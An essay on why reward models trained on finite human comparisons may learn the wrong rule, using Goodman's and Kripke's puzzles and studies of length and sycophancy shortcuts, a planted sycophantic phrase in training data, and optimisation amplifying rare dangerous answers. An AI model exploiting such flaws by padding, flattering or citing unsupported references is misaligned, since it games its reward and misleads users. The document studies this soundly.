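The citation rule resembles "grue" because it matches the accuracy rule on everything examined so far and differs from it elsewhere. Assuming that past patterns will continue doesn't help the developer choose between the rules, because both describe past patterns and they can't both continue. Goodman's answer was that we project "green" because the word is entrenched in how we classify and predict things. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), calls this conclusion somewhat pessimistic, since the entrenchment may be a historical accident.

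Saul Kripke's puzzle, from his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, concerns meaning. Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, quus:

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

All her past sums fit quus as well as they fit addition, so if she wants to go on as before, perhaps she should answer 5. She may reply that she is applying the same function as always. Kripke asks "who is to say what function this was?" in a passage that the philosopher Ted Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*.

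The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the problem isn't ignorance, since the sceptic grants her a perfect memory and complete access to every relevant fact about her mind and behaviour. If she still can't point to a fact that made addition the rule she was following, the sceptic concludes that there was none. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke endorses neither this argument nor the solution he goes on to describe, but presents them as what struck him in Wittgenstein.

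Hume and Goodman assume that a prediction about the next case will turn out right or wrong, but Kripke's sceptic challenges even that assumption. When the clinicians chose A over B, they saw no citations and may never have thought about them. If nothing about the clinicians determined that they were following the accuracy rule rather than the citation rule, then their judgements don't make 0.4 the correct score for the long answer and 2.6 a mistake.

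### A test with longer numbers

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply Kripke's argument to language models. They treat the training data as the model's finite history of use. Developers usually test a model on held-out examples, but these only add another finite set of cases. A model that gets 2,000 new sums right might be adding, or following a quus-like rule that differs from addition outside the test. The argument also applies to tests on unfamiliar material, and Barman and colleagues suspect that some tests researchers describe this way are close to the training data.

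They illustrate the point with Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it on 50,000 additions of numbers with up to 20 digits, then tested it on 2,000 sums in each range of lengths, counting an answer as correct only if every digit was right. A second version had a positional aid that showed which column each digit belonged to, but not how to carry.

| Version | Up to 20 digits | 21 to 22 digits | 23 to 24 digits |
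|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.12% | 0% | 0% |
| With positional aid | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |

The contrast between the rows is more informative than the collapse in the first. Both versions learned from the same kind of sums but extended them very differently because of structure that the researchers had added. Barman and colleagues also attribute the difference mainly to the aid, which constrains how the model extends its examples.

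The collapse itself is weaker support for Kripke's argument. People who understand addition also make more mistakes with longer numbers, and carrying out a rule badly is different from following another rule. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their test combines two abilities, representing longer numbers and adding them. In another experiment, they gave models an explicit procedure for adding digit by digit and asked them to write out each step. The larger Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those 90 answers came with a correct sequence of steps. Similarly, a reward model may agree with the clinicians without following their reasons.

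Barman and colleagues tested arithmetic, geometry and school word problems, not reward models. They chose these subjects because the correct extension of each rule is known independently. They could see accuracy fall from 92% to 34% because anyone can check a 24-digit sum with a calculator. A developer has no such check for the long answer, so if a reward model's accuracy fell as sharply on answers with citations, the developer could not tell from its scores.

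### What might settle the rule

One reply to Kripke is that a person means addition because she is disposed to answer with the sum when asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the main objections. Dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for anyone to add. They also include mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and this answer would be correct if her dispositions determined what she meant. Finally, a rule determines what someone should say, which doesn't follow from what she is disposed to say.

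Simon Blackburn answered the first objection by comparing people to a glass, which is disposed to break on a distant star even though nobody could ever take it there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could be on the star and still be the same glass, but a person who could add numbers of any length might need a brain the size of the universe, so how such a being would answer is not a fact about the actual person.

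This reply works better for a reward model than for Kripke's adder. Predictive warrant concerns what specified people would judge under specified conditions, which is a disposition. A clinician can read 400 words and five articles, so there is a fact about which answer she would choose, even though the 10,000 comparisons don't reveal it. Boghossian's point matters for outputs that nobody could judge, such as a program too long for anyone to read. What programmers would think of it if they had far greater abilities is not a fact about their present judgement. The objection about mistakes affects normative warrant. Hurried annotators would choose the long answer, but that doesn't make it better, even by their own standards. The reward model's disposition to return 2.6 doesn't make that score correct either, because if it did, the model could never make a mistake.

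The accuracy rule seems simpler, since the citation rule adds an exception to it, but how simple a rule is depends on the language we use to state it. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses this point to explain why appealing to simplicity doesn't solve Goodman's riddle. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would describe green emeralds as grue before the chosen date and bleen afterwards, which sounds more complicated than "all emeralds are grue". Aaronson adds that people who define their basic concepts "against the grain of the world" shouldn't be surprised when they make wrong predictions. That seems right, but we learn from experience which concepts go with the grain, and the clinicians' comparisons contain no experience of citations.

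A neural network's language is the set of features it computes from a text. Applying the accuracy rule to the long answer requires checking whether five references support the sentences before them, while applying the citation rule requires only detecting that there are references. The accuracy rule may therefore be harder for the network, even though it is shorter in English.

Every learning system needs some inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to one rule among those that fit its data. Training a reward model selects one such rule, so in practice it settles Goodman's question in some way. Whether we should trust that rule depends on why we think the bias suits the task. The positional aid worked because its designers knew that we add numbers column by column. No one has comparable knowledge of how clinicians weigh accuracy, completeness and tone in texts of every kind. Barman and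 colleagues add that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can in principle carry out any computable procedure. This shows that such a network could contain the right rule, but not that training will find it.

Another approach, learning in the limit, requires only that the learner eventually gets the rule right. Suppose the developer assumes the accuracy rule holds for all answers and gives it up at the first clear counterexample. She is right from the start if the rule is true, and otherwise she will find out once a counterexample turns up. Barman and colleagues object that this assumes "accurate" keeps the same meaning as cases accumulate, which Kripke's sceptic disputes.

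*Law without law* (2017), a work on the foundations of physics, illustrates a more practical objection with two tests that an observer could apply to a long series of ones. One test checks whether the latest digit is a one. The other gives the same result until the series reaches some enormous length N, and the opposite result afterwards. A theorem about what happens once the series is long enough applies to both tests, so before N the observer can't use it to choose which to bet on. Similarly, a developer who keeps collecting comparisons will probably come across citations at some point, but has to score the long answer today.

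The developer could also write down the rule that answers are scored for accuracy and a reference counts only if it supports the text. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that a written rule can still be interpreted in more than one way, because no rule contains the criteria for its own application. They describe the flying wedge, a tactic in American football in which the whole team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. It broke no rule, but the sport banned it because it was dangerous and dull. A policy could similarly fill its answers with references that support the text but don't help the reader.

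Their argument shows only that a written rule leaves some interpretations open. The ban did stop the wedge, and an instruction to open every reference rules out the citation rule on any normal reading. But a model can still fail to carry out a clear rule. When Barman and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B step by step how to check whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive, it did better on short and moderate sequences, but its accuracy still collapsed on long ones.

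In the solution that Kripke describes on Wittgenstein's behalf, we say that someone means addition when her answers agree with the community's often enough, especially on simple sums, and her mistakes are not bizarre. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies this idea to machines. It argues that a system can produce outputs that match a pattern without following a rule, because following a rule means taking part in a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does.

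Barman and colleagues draw on this to contrast an ongoing practice, in which people hold a speaker to a rule, with a test, in which a model is only checked against a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". The contrast fits reward models well because the 10,000 comparisons are also such a record. If a clinician gave top marks to an answer with an invented reference, her colleagues could object and she could change her mind, but the comparisons provide no such objections.

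But a community's past judgements are also finite, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the sceptic can demand a fact about the speech community just as she demands one about the individual. The community may have no settled view on a new kind of case until someone raises it. There may also be more than one community, since the hurried annotators and the clinicians would each correct the other's judgements. Shared practice can explain what would make 0.4 the right score for the long answer, but the developer learns that score only by asking people who take part in the practice to judge the answer.

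### If the argument applies to everyone

This argument seems to prove too much. Clinicians also learned to judge advice from a finite number of cases, and their past judgements also fit the rule "accurate until 2027, and the opposite afterwards". If we had to distrust the reward model's score just because past cases fit more than one rule, we would also have to distrust the clinicians who are supposed to check it, and every scientific prediction. Hume himself wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience.

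This objection succeeds against anyone who treats the general argument as a problem only for machines. Barman and colleagues take from Kripke the lesson that we shouldn't expect models to learn rules from finite use. But people learn from finite use too, so the philosophical argument can't show that people and models differ. Only experiments can show that, and the experiments by Barman and colleagues support a difference for the models and tasks they tested.

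Even if we set radical scepticism aside, we can't rule out the citation rule. Kripke calls the quus hypothesis "absolutely wild", and nobody needs to collect evidence against it. But the citation rule is an ordinary hypothesis that describes how some hurried people judge. Researchers have found reward models that rely on similar shortcuts, and models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points can disagree about new outputs.

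We also have more reason to trust a clinician than a reward model to extend her past judgements. Her colleagues have seen her judge answers with references before, even if not in this collection, and they share much of her sense of which cases are alike. Buckner describes an evolutionary explanation in which people find green things similar, but not grue things, because recognising green things was useful to our ancestors. Neural networks don't share that history, and some of the features they use to classify images are incomprehensible to people. These features help explain why tiny changes to a picture can fool a network. This doesn't guarantee that the clinician is right about the long answer, but it gives us evidence about how she will judge it that we don't have for the network.

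Another difference is that the developer trains the policy on the reward model's scores. This makes the reward model's mistakes more common in the policy's answers, but not in the clinician's.

The practical problem is therefore much narrower than the philosophical one. The developer can ignore rules that no network would plausibly learn, and rules that differ only on outputs the policy will never write. The remaining rules fit the comparisons, are easy for the network to learn, and give different scores to the answers the policy is starting to produce. To distinguish the accuracy rule from the citation rule, clinicians could compare well-referenced answers that are wrong with plain answers that are right. But somebody has to suspect that citations matter before arranging such a test, and the policy may come to rely on a feature nobody has thought of.

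## What makes a reward model choose one rule

When two reward models fit the same comparisons equally well but disagree about the long answer with citations, the difference must come from their inductive biases. These depend on what each network learned before training on the comparisons, which features of a text it detects easily, how it turns a text into a score, and whether it has a written standard to apply.

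### What pretraining contributes

The language model that a reward model starts from has learned to predict the next word-piece in a huge collection of text. This pretraining tends to give texts with similar meanings similar internal states. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out how these states carry a vote on one pair of answers over to a third answer. If training adjusts only the last layer, which turns internal states into scores, each vote changes the third answer's score by:

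change = step size × force × [state of new answer · (state of chosen answer − state of rejected answer)]

The force is again the probability the model gives to the other choice. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two states and adding the results. The new answer's score rises if its state is closer to the chosen answer's state than to the rejected answer's.

Suppose an internal state had only two numbers, rather than thousands, one for how cautious the advice is and one for how much the text looks like published research. Answer A has the state (2, 1), answer B has (0, 0), and the long answer has (0.5, 4). For the long answer, the term in square brackets is 0.5 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 5. For a plain, cautious answer with the state (2, 0), it is 4. A vote for A therefore raises the long answer's score more than the plain one's, although the annotator may have cared only about caution.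 In another network, a mention of blood might not count as a sign of research, so A would have the state (2, 0). The term would then be 1 for the long answer and 4 for the plain one, so the same vote would raise the plain answer's score more.

Training normally changes the whole network, which adds terms that the formula leaves out, but the formula's predictions still matched Razin and colleagues' experiments with full training. In one experiment, the prompts asked whether a language model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers were four ways of agreeing, and the rejected ones were four ways of disagreeing. After training, reward models of the usual kind ranked paraphrases of these answers perfectly. The pretrained states had grouped the answers by meaning, as a developer would hope.

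Pretraining can also affect scores in ways unrelated to the annotators. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The models scored words as answers to 54 prompts, half variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asking for the worst thing. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency concerns individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom", and communion concerns relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends".

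For the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The effect sizes were medium, between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words, even in versions that had only been pretrained.

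The ten models also differed in their preference data and training methods, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed for about a third of the training, and then stopped narrowing. They also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection. More data reduced the gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

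That figure doesn't hold for every pair of base models. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also differed greatly from each other. But their training method preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may preserve its biases too.

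If two reward models learn from the same votes and one ranks "freedom" first while the other ranks "love" first, the votes can't be the source of the difference. At least one model also fails to predict what the annotators would choose. So the scores only partly extend human feedback, because they also extend whatever the base model had already learned. That influence is human in the sense that pretraining text is mostly human writing, but the people who wrote it were not judging health answers, and Llama and Gemma learned different things from human writing.

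The study doesn't show how much this matters for a 400-word answer about a cough. It used one-word answers to questions about values, and most comparisons probably have little bearing on those questions. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in answers of several word-pieces, but those answers were still very short.

### Features that stand in for quality

Even if two networks start with the same internal states, training on the comparisons may teach them to reward a feature that merely accompanies good answers. Suppose each pair of health answers has a fuller and a terser one, and clinicians choose the fuller one 70% of the time because it usually leaves out less. The network can assess accuracy only roughly, and the clinicians choose the answer it rates as more accurate 75% of the time. If the two signals err independently, the best-fitting reward model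 adds 1.10 points to the answer that seems more accurate (ln(0.75/0.25)) and 0.85 to the fuller one (ln(0.70/0.30)).

The bonus for length improves the predictions on these pairs. But the network still adds it when the policy pads an answer with sentences that add nothing. The padded version scores 0.85 more than the original, so the formula predicts that 70% of clinicians would prefer it. If the network could assess accuracy perfectly, the bonus would do little to improve its predictions. Reward models are therefore most likely to learn shortcuts where the real reason for a preference is hard to detect.

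According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), if a large share of the preferred answers are detailed or polite, training may increase the weight the reward model gives these features, even for prompts where they are irrelevant. Headings, bullet points and agreement with the user can gain weight in the same way.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested this by planting a shortcut. The researchers added a sycophantic phrase to part of HelpSteer3, a collection of human comparisons, so that the phrase became a strong but unreliable sign of the better answer. They tested reward models on flattering answers that were wrong. The comparison included two methods designed to filter out such signals, and the standard Bradley-Terry model was generally the least accurate on natural examples, particularly when much of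 the training data contained the phrase. The researchers knew the phrase was a shortcut because they had planted it, whereas developers usually have to guess which signals are shortcuts.

One way to remove a shortcut is to separate the features that should determine the score from those that should not. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the network's representation of an answer into a part for each. With this method, the average reward for preferred answers to mathematical problems hardly changed with length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups. The method was also substantially less sensitive to length and sycophancy than strong alternatives.

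*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that part of the link between length and reward is legitimate, because longer answers can contain more useful information. A flat line therefore isn't always the right result. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that simple features also help to predict what annotators choose. They gave ten language models extra information about each answer, including its length, its toxicity and whether it was a refusal. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, performance rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. Removing a shortcut may therefore make a reward model worse at predicting annotators who like long answers. The model would then have more normative warrant but less predictive warrant, unless the developer also changes whose judgement the score is meant to predict.

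A reward model's tendency to agree with the user is particularly hard to remove. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used questions that the reward model got right when the user made no suggestion, then added correct or incorrect suggestions. The researchers could not reduce the model's agreement with incorrect suggestions without reducing its agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. In the model's internal states, agreement with the user lay along the same direction as useful signals.

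Correcting one shortcut can also push the policy towards another. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes work by Beigi and colleagues in which training a policy to exploit either length or sycophancy also increased the other. If so, a developer who removes the bonus for length should check whether sycophancy has increased.

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that two kinds of hidden factors produce the text, spurious ones and ones that reflect the intended preferences. They prove that, under their assumptions, the data can identify the factors that reflect the intended preferences, even without any direct indicator of the spurious ones. But this guarantee is unlikely to help with the long answer, because none of the short answers has citations.

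### A score, a probability or a written verdict

The usual reward model returns a number from its last layer, while direct preference optimisation takes the score from the policy's own probabilities:

implicit score = β × ln(probability under trained model / probability under starting model)

Usual and implicit reward models can share the same comparisons, loss and starting network, but Razin and colleagues found that they extend the comparisons to new answers differently. In the experiment with agreeing and disagreeing answers, both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. When the answers were paraphrased, the usual models still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

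An implicit score depends on the exact word-pieces in an answer. Training that makes "wait three weeks" more likely can make "hold off for twenty-one days" less likely, because all wordings share a fixed total probability. The second wording's score can then fall even though it means the same thing. The usual score depends on the model's internal representation of the whole answer, which may be nearly the same for both wordings.

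Razin and colleagues also tested the rival explanation that an implicit reward model does worse because it has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They used a puzzle in which a valid route visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model recognised valid routes in 99.3% of new cases, compared with 98.0% for the usual model, but it could not produce a single one. An implicit model can therefore learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them.

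They then compared the two kinds on more realistic data, using six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The training comparisons came from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model, not from people. The table gives average pairwise accuracy:

| Test answers | Usual score | Implicit score |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
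| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The last row is an exception to the claim that implicit rewards generalise worse, and Razin and colleagues do not establish its cause. When they trained on mathematics instead, the usual models got 98.8% on a differently worded set of mathematical answers, against 51.5% for the implicit ones. But on general chat and code, both were close to guessing, at 50.5% and 51.7%. A bias that helps with new wording may therefore not help on a new subject.

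A third form is the generative reward model, a language model that writes its verdict as text, often after reasoning about the answers. When judging the long answer, it might write that the third reference concerns children and rate the answer lower for that reason. Reasoning can help the model use knowledge that a single learned score might not reflect.

In an early demonstration, *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes a Llama model of 8 billion parameters that wrote several lines of reasoning about each pair and was trained to favour those that led to the right verdict. The training pairs came from mathematics, code and logic. On new pairs from the same collection, the reasoning model got 90.2% right, compared with about 94% for a Bradley-Terry model. On reasoning problems from RewardBench, a separate test set, the reasoning model got 87.2% right, while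 the Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance. The Bradley-Terry model therefore fitted the original kind of pair better but was much worse at extending what it had learned.

How a model learns to reason also matters. In another version, Mahan and colleagues showed a model the correct verdicts, had it write justifications for them, and trained the reward model on those justifications. This reward model matched the first on familiar pairs, but on RewardBench it did worse than the original language model without any training. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the justifications differed too much from what the model would have written by itself.

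*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) provides a cleaner comparison, because its two 32-billion-parameter judges had the same base model and training data. One gave only a verdict, and the other reasoned first. Their accuracy on RewardBench was:

| Category | Verdict only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Difficult chat | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Safety | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Reasoning | 90.9% | 98.3% |
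| Overall | 90.4% | 91.2% |

Reasoning helped most where an answer has steps that a judge can check, and it made the judge slightly worse at comparing ordinary conversation. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a model with the usual kind of score, did better overall than the judge with or without reasoning, at 94.3%. But when picking the best of 32 answers to mathematical problems, it chose correctly 56.3% of the time, compared with 89.8% for the reasoning judge.

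More recent work doesn't find a general winner either. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on preferences for different styles of answer, and the best got 69.97% of pairs right. Models that return only a score best balanced accuracy and consistency, while generative models did much worse on writing. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) combines the two approaches by having a model reason before it returns a score. The combined model scored 82.8% on RM-Bench, a test set unlike its training data, and did better than a generative model. The researchers attribute the gain to less reliance on superficial features.

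A reward model that reasons before judging can still misjudge answers to problems it can solve. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, found that generative reward models did so on between 14% and 37% of such problems. When they trained a model to solve each problem before judging answers to it, and rewarded both steps, its average accuracy on four test sets rose from about 67% to 72.7%. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that judges rewarded only for their reasoning during training can also give verdicts that contradict that reasoning. If a generative reward model writes that it has checked the five references, the developer still has to find out whether it did.

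### Giving the judge a written standard

A developer can also tell the judging model what to look for. In *RLBFF* (2025), a language model receives a prompt, an answer and a principle, and learns to say whether the answer satisfies the principle. The score is ln P(yes) − ln P(no), so a probability of 80% for yes gives a score of 1.39. A rubric is a list of such criteria, often with weights. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the total as:

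reward = sum over criteria of (weight of the criterion × score on the criterion)

A rubric for the cough question might give two thirds of the weight to accurate advice and one third to references that support the text. It gives no credit for merely having references, so it rules out the citation rule if the judge applies the criteria correctly. The survey describes general principles as a prior over possible criteria. In the Bayesian account of fitting, the rubric would change how plausible each rule is before any votes, whereas 10,000 comparisons of short answers could not help choose between the rules.

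A written criterion is also an inductive bias, but somebody chose it and can defend it. A clinician who writes that a reference must support the text has judged a whole class of answers, including ones nobody has written yet. Pretraining gives the developer no such statement to examine. *Open Rubric System* (2026) adds that a single learned score can hide which criterion determined a judgement, whereas people can read and edit written criteria.

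The criterion works only if the judge, whether a person or a program, applies it correctly. If the judge marks the references as supporting the text without opening them, the long answer gets full marks and the judge is in effect using the citation rule again. Similarly, in the arithmetic experiments, models had an explicit procedure and still did not follow it reliably.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) shows how much room a principle leaves for interpretation. Its judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 on principles written for the task. With one method of writing the rubrics, 47% of the scores for preferred answers were 80 or above, but so were 28% of the scores for rejected answers. The judge was also more accurate on pairs that hard rules decided than on pairs that depended on principles. A rule that leaves little to interpretation is easier to apply, but a developer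 can't write one for everything that makes health advice good.

A judge may even act against the principle it was given. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model used Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, to compare answers. A rubric-based reward model fitted to these comparisons gave sycophancy a positive weight. Because the rubric listed sycophancy as a separate item, the researchers could see the problem and penalise it, which made the reward less sensitive to users' stated opinions. They also fitted a version in which undesirable behaviours could not receive positive weights. Both fixes work only for features that the rubric lists.

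Adding criteria can also make judgements worse. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compared several methods on three general test sets for reward models. A language model averaged 87.0 when judging without a rubric, but the method that used self-generated rubrics averaged only 78.5. The researchers attribute such drops to poor criteria, which replace the judge's general sense of quality without offering anything better. Rubrics learned by the paper's own method averaged 87.2, and a Skywork model that gives the usual kind of score averaged 90.3. The learned rubrics did much better than Skywork on following precise instructions (81.9 against 64.1) but much worse on one of the safety tests (72.4 against 96.7). Skywork's developers had trained it on safety comparisons made for that purpose.

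*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports a proof that any finite, fixed set of criteria completely fails to capture some true reward function. The survey uses this result to argue for rubrics over single scores, but it also applies to any rubric whose criteria stay the same. The proof also shows less than it seems to, because the function that a rubric misses may be one that no clinician would endorse. The more practical risk is that the policy starts writing answers with faults that the rubric's writers didn't foresee.

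### When a bias is a reason to trust a score

The fact that a network learned one rule rather than another is no reason to believe that the rule is right, since a coin toss between the accuracy rule and the citation rule would also pick one. To justify the long answer's score, the developer needs some reason to think that the network's bias matches how clinicians judge.

A good rubric supplies a little of the kind of knowledge that made the positional aid work for addition. The developer has to judge the biases that come from pretraining by how well they have worked in the past.

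The developer could build such a record by leaving out one kind of answer at a time. For example, she trains a reward model without any answers that contain lists, then checks whether it predicts the clinicians' votes on answers that do. She repeats this with dosages, dialogues and seven other kinds. If the predictions are good for nine of the ten, this is evidence that they will be good for answers with citations too, because each success involved a kind of answer that was missing from the training comparisons. If citations are no more unusual than the other kinds, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of another success as (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 83%.

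The number is only as reliable as the assumption behind it. Ten tests that all change the wording would give little evidence about a new subject, as the mathematics-trained models show. The clinicians' votes also matter, because a network that favours impressive references, as hurried annotators do, would pass every test those annotators judged.

The tests would also use answers that nobody had selected for their scores, so nine successes in ten would be much weaker evidence about the answers the policy writes once it trains on the reward model.

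## Statistical guarantees and their limits under optimisation

The developer's record of nine successes in ten is an informal reason to trust a reward model on a new kind of answer. Statistical learning theory gives a formal reason for the narrower claim that a reward model that predicts votes well on one source of comparisons will keep doing so on further comparisons from that source. Training a policy on the scores changes the source, so the guarantee doesn't cover comparisons between the trained policy's answers.

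### Further comparisons from the same source

Suppose the developer set aside 2,000 pairs of short health answers before training, and several clinicians have judged each pair. Count the reward model as wrong on a pair if it gives the higher score to the answer that most of them reject. It is wrong on 5% of the pairs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, limits how misleading this figure can be:

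P(observed and true error rates differ by ε or more) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²)

With N = 2,000, the observed rate has at least a 95% probability of being within 3 percentage points of the true rate. This holds for a network of any size, and requires only that the 2,000 pairs are drawn independently from the same source as the future pairs and that the developer did not use them to choose the reward model.

The training comparisons fail that last condition, because training picked the reward model for its fit to them. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual remedy, which is to ask for an estimate that holds for every candidate rule at once. With H candidate rules and N comparisons, the following is true with probability 1 − δ:

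largest gap between observed and true error ≤ √((ln(2H) + ln(1/δ)) / 2N)

For a million rules, 100,000 comparisons and a δ of 5%, the gap is below one percentage point. But a reward model with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. The formula then allows a gap of 235, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Zhao explains that such bounds are often uninformative for modern networks because they depend on how many rules the network could represent, regardless of which one training selects. In practice, the developer's guarantee comes from the pairs she set aside.

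### When the policy changes the pairs

Once the policy has trained on the scores, it writes different answers, so the pairs that matter occur with different frequencies. Take the true error on the old source to be 5%. The error in use is a sum over all possible pairs:

error in use = sum of (frequency in use), over the pairs on which the reward model is wrong

If no pair is more than C times as frequent in use as it was in training, each term is at most C times its old value, and so is the total:

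error in use ≤ C × error on the training distribution

The error is at most 10% when C = 2 and at most 50%, the error rate of guessing, when C = 10. It reaches these limits only if the policy moves towards exactly those pairs on which the reward model is wrong, and it could fall if the policy moves elsewhere. But training rewards the policy for writing what the reward model overrates, so the developer can't assume that the move is harmless.

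C also grows quickly because a pair contains two answers. If the policy becomes 3.2 times as likely to produce each answer, the pair becomes 10 times as likely. Suppose the scores for a prompt span one point. With β at 1, the best policy under the standard objective makes no answer more than 2.7 times as likely as before and no pair more than 7.4 times as likely, so the bound is 37%. With β at 0.1, the factor for a single answer can reach 22,000, so the bound is useless.

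For pairs that never occurred in training, C is infinite, and Zhao proves that no better method could restore the guarantee. Suppose two rules fit the old pairs equally well, as the accuracy rule and the citation rule do, but disagree on all new pairs. Any reward model is then wrong on at least half of the new pairs under one of the two rules. If 40% of the pairs in use contain citations and the old source had none, no method that relies only on the old comparisons can guarantee an error below 20%. Strictly speaking, C is finite for a language model because it gives every string some probability, but the probability of a whole text can be so small that this makes no practical difference.

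Ben-David and colleagues derived a bound for domain adaptation that does not involve C. As Zhao presents it, the error on new pairs is at most the sum of three terms: the error on old pairs, the largest change from old pairs to new in how often any two candidate rules disagree, and the smallest combined error that a single rule could achieve on old and new pairs. The accuracy rule and the citation rule never disagree on the old pairs. If a network can represent both, and they disagree on 40% of the new pairs, the middle term is at least 40 percentage points. The developer can measure such disagreement without asking anyone, but she needs clinicians' votes on the new answers to measure the last term.

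### A rare mistake and ten thousand draws

Selecting answers by score favours those the reward model overrates, even if they are too rare to noticeably affect its accuracy. Suppose one answer in 10,000 tells people to treat their cough with a drug that is dangerous for them, in language that the reward model scores highly. A collection of 20,000 comparisons contains 40,000 answers, including about four of this kind. If the reward model overrates all four, it gets at most four more comparisons wrong, and its pairwise accuracy falls by at most 0.02 percentage points, which no developer would notice.

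Now the developer uses best-of-n with 10,000 draws. The chance that at least one draw is of the dangerous kind is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. If the reward model rates such answers above all others, best-of-n selects one whenever any are drawn, so their share rises from 0.01% of the policy's output to 63% of the selected answers.

The KL divergence does not make this look extreme. For best-of-n it has a simple upper limit:

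KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 10,000 this is 8.2 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The transfer bound is more informative here. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely as before, so a mistake that affects one answer in 10,000 could affect every answer chosen from 10,000 draws. The actual figure is 63%, not far below that limit.

### Low error and high regret

A policy's regret is how far its average quality falls short of the best achievable. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a small enough average error in the scores guarantees a small regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic training distributions under which a reward model with that error can still lead to a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalises movement away from the starting model.

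A simple case shows why the guarantee is hard to use. The reward model's error on any particular answer is at most its average error divided by that answer's probability. A policy that always picks the top-scoring answer can fall short of the best answer by at most twice the largest error, because the score may overrate the chosen answer and underrate the best one. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the rarest answer has a probability of one in 10,000. Guaranteeing that this regret stays below 0.1 then requires an average error below 0.000005. Real answers can be far rarer, which makes the required error even smaller.

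The dangerous cough answers illustrate the failure. Suppose ordinary answers have a quality of 1 and are correctly scored 1, while dangerous ones have a quality of 0 but are scored 2. The reward model's average error is only 0.0002 points because dangerous answers are rare. Without a penalty, the policy with the highest average score produces only dangerous answers. With a KL penalty and β at 0.1, the one-point lead still multiplies their odds by 22,000, and they make up 69% of the optimal policy's answers. Average quality drops from nearly 1 to 0.31.

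The result depends on bad answers being rare enough in the training distribution. If the clinicians had judged thousands of dangerous answers, a reward model that overrated them would have had a visibly high error. It is also a worst-case result. It proves that a reward model with a low error could be this harmful, but not that training produces such a model or how often. Whether a network overrates a rare kind of answer depends on its inductive bias, which the theorem does not address.

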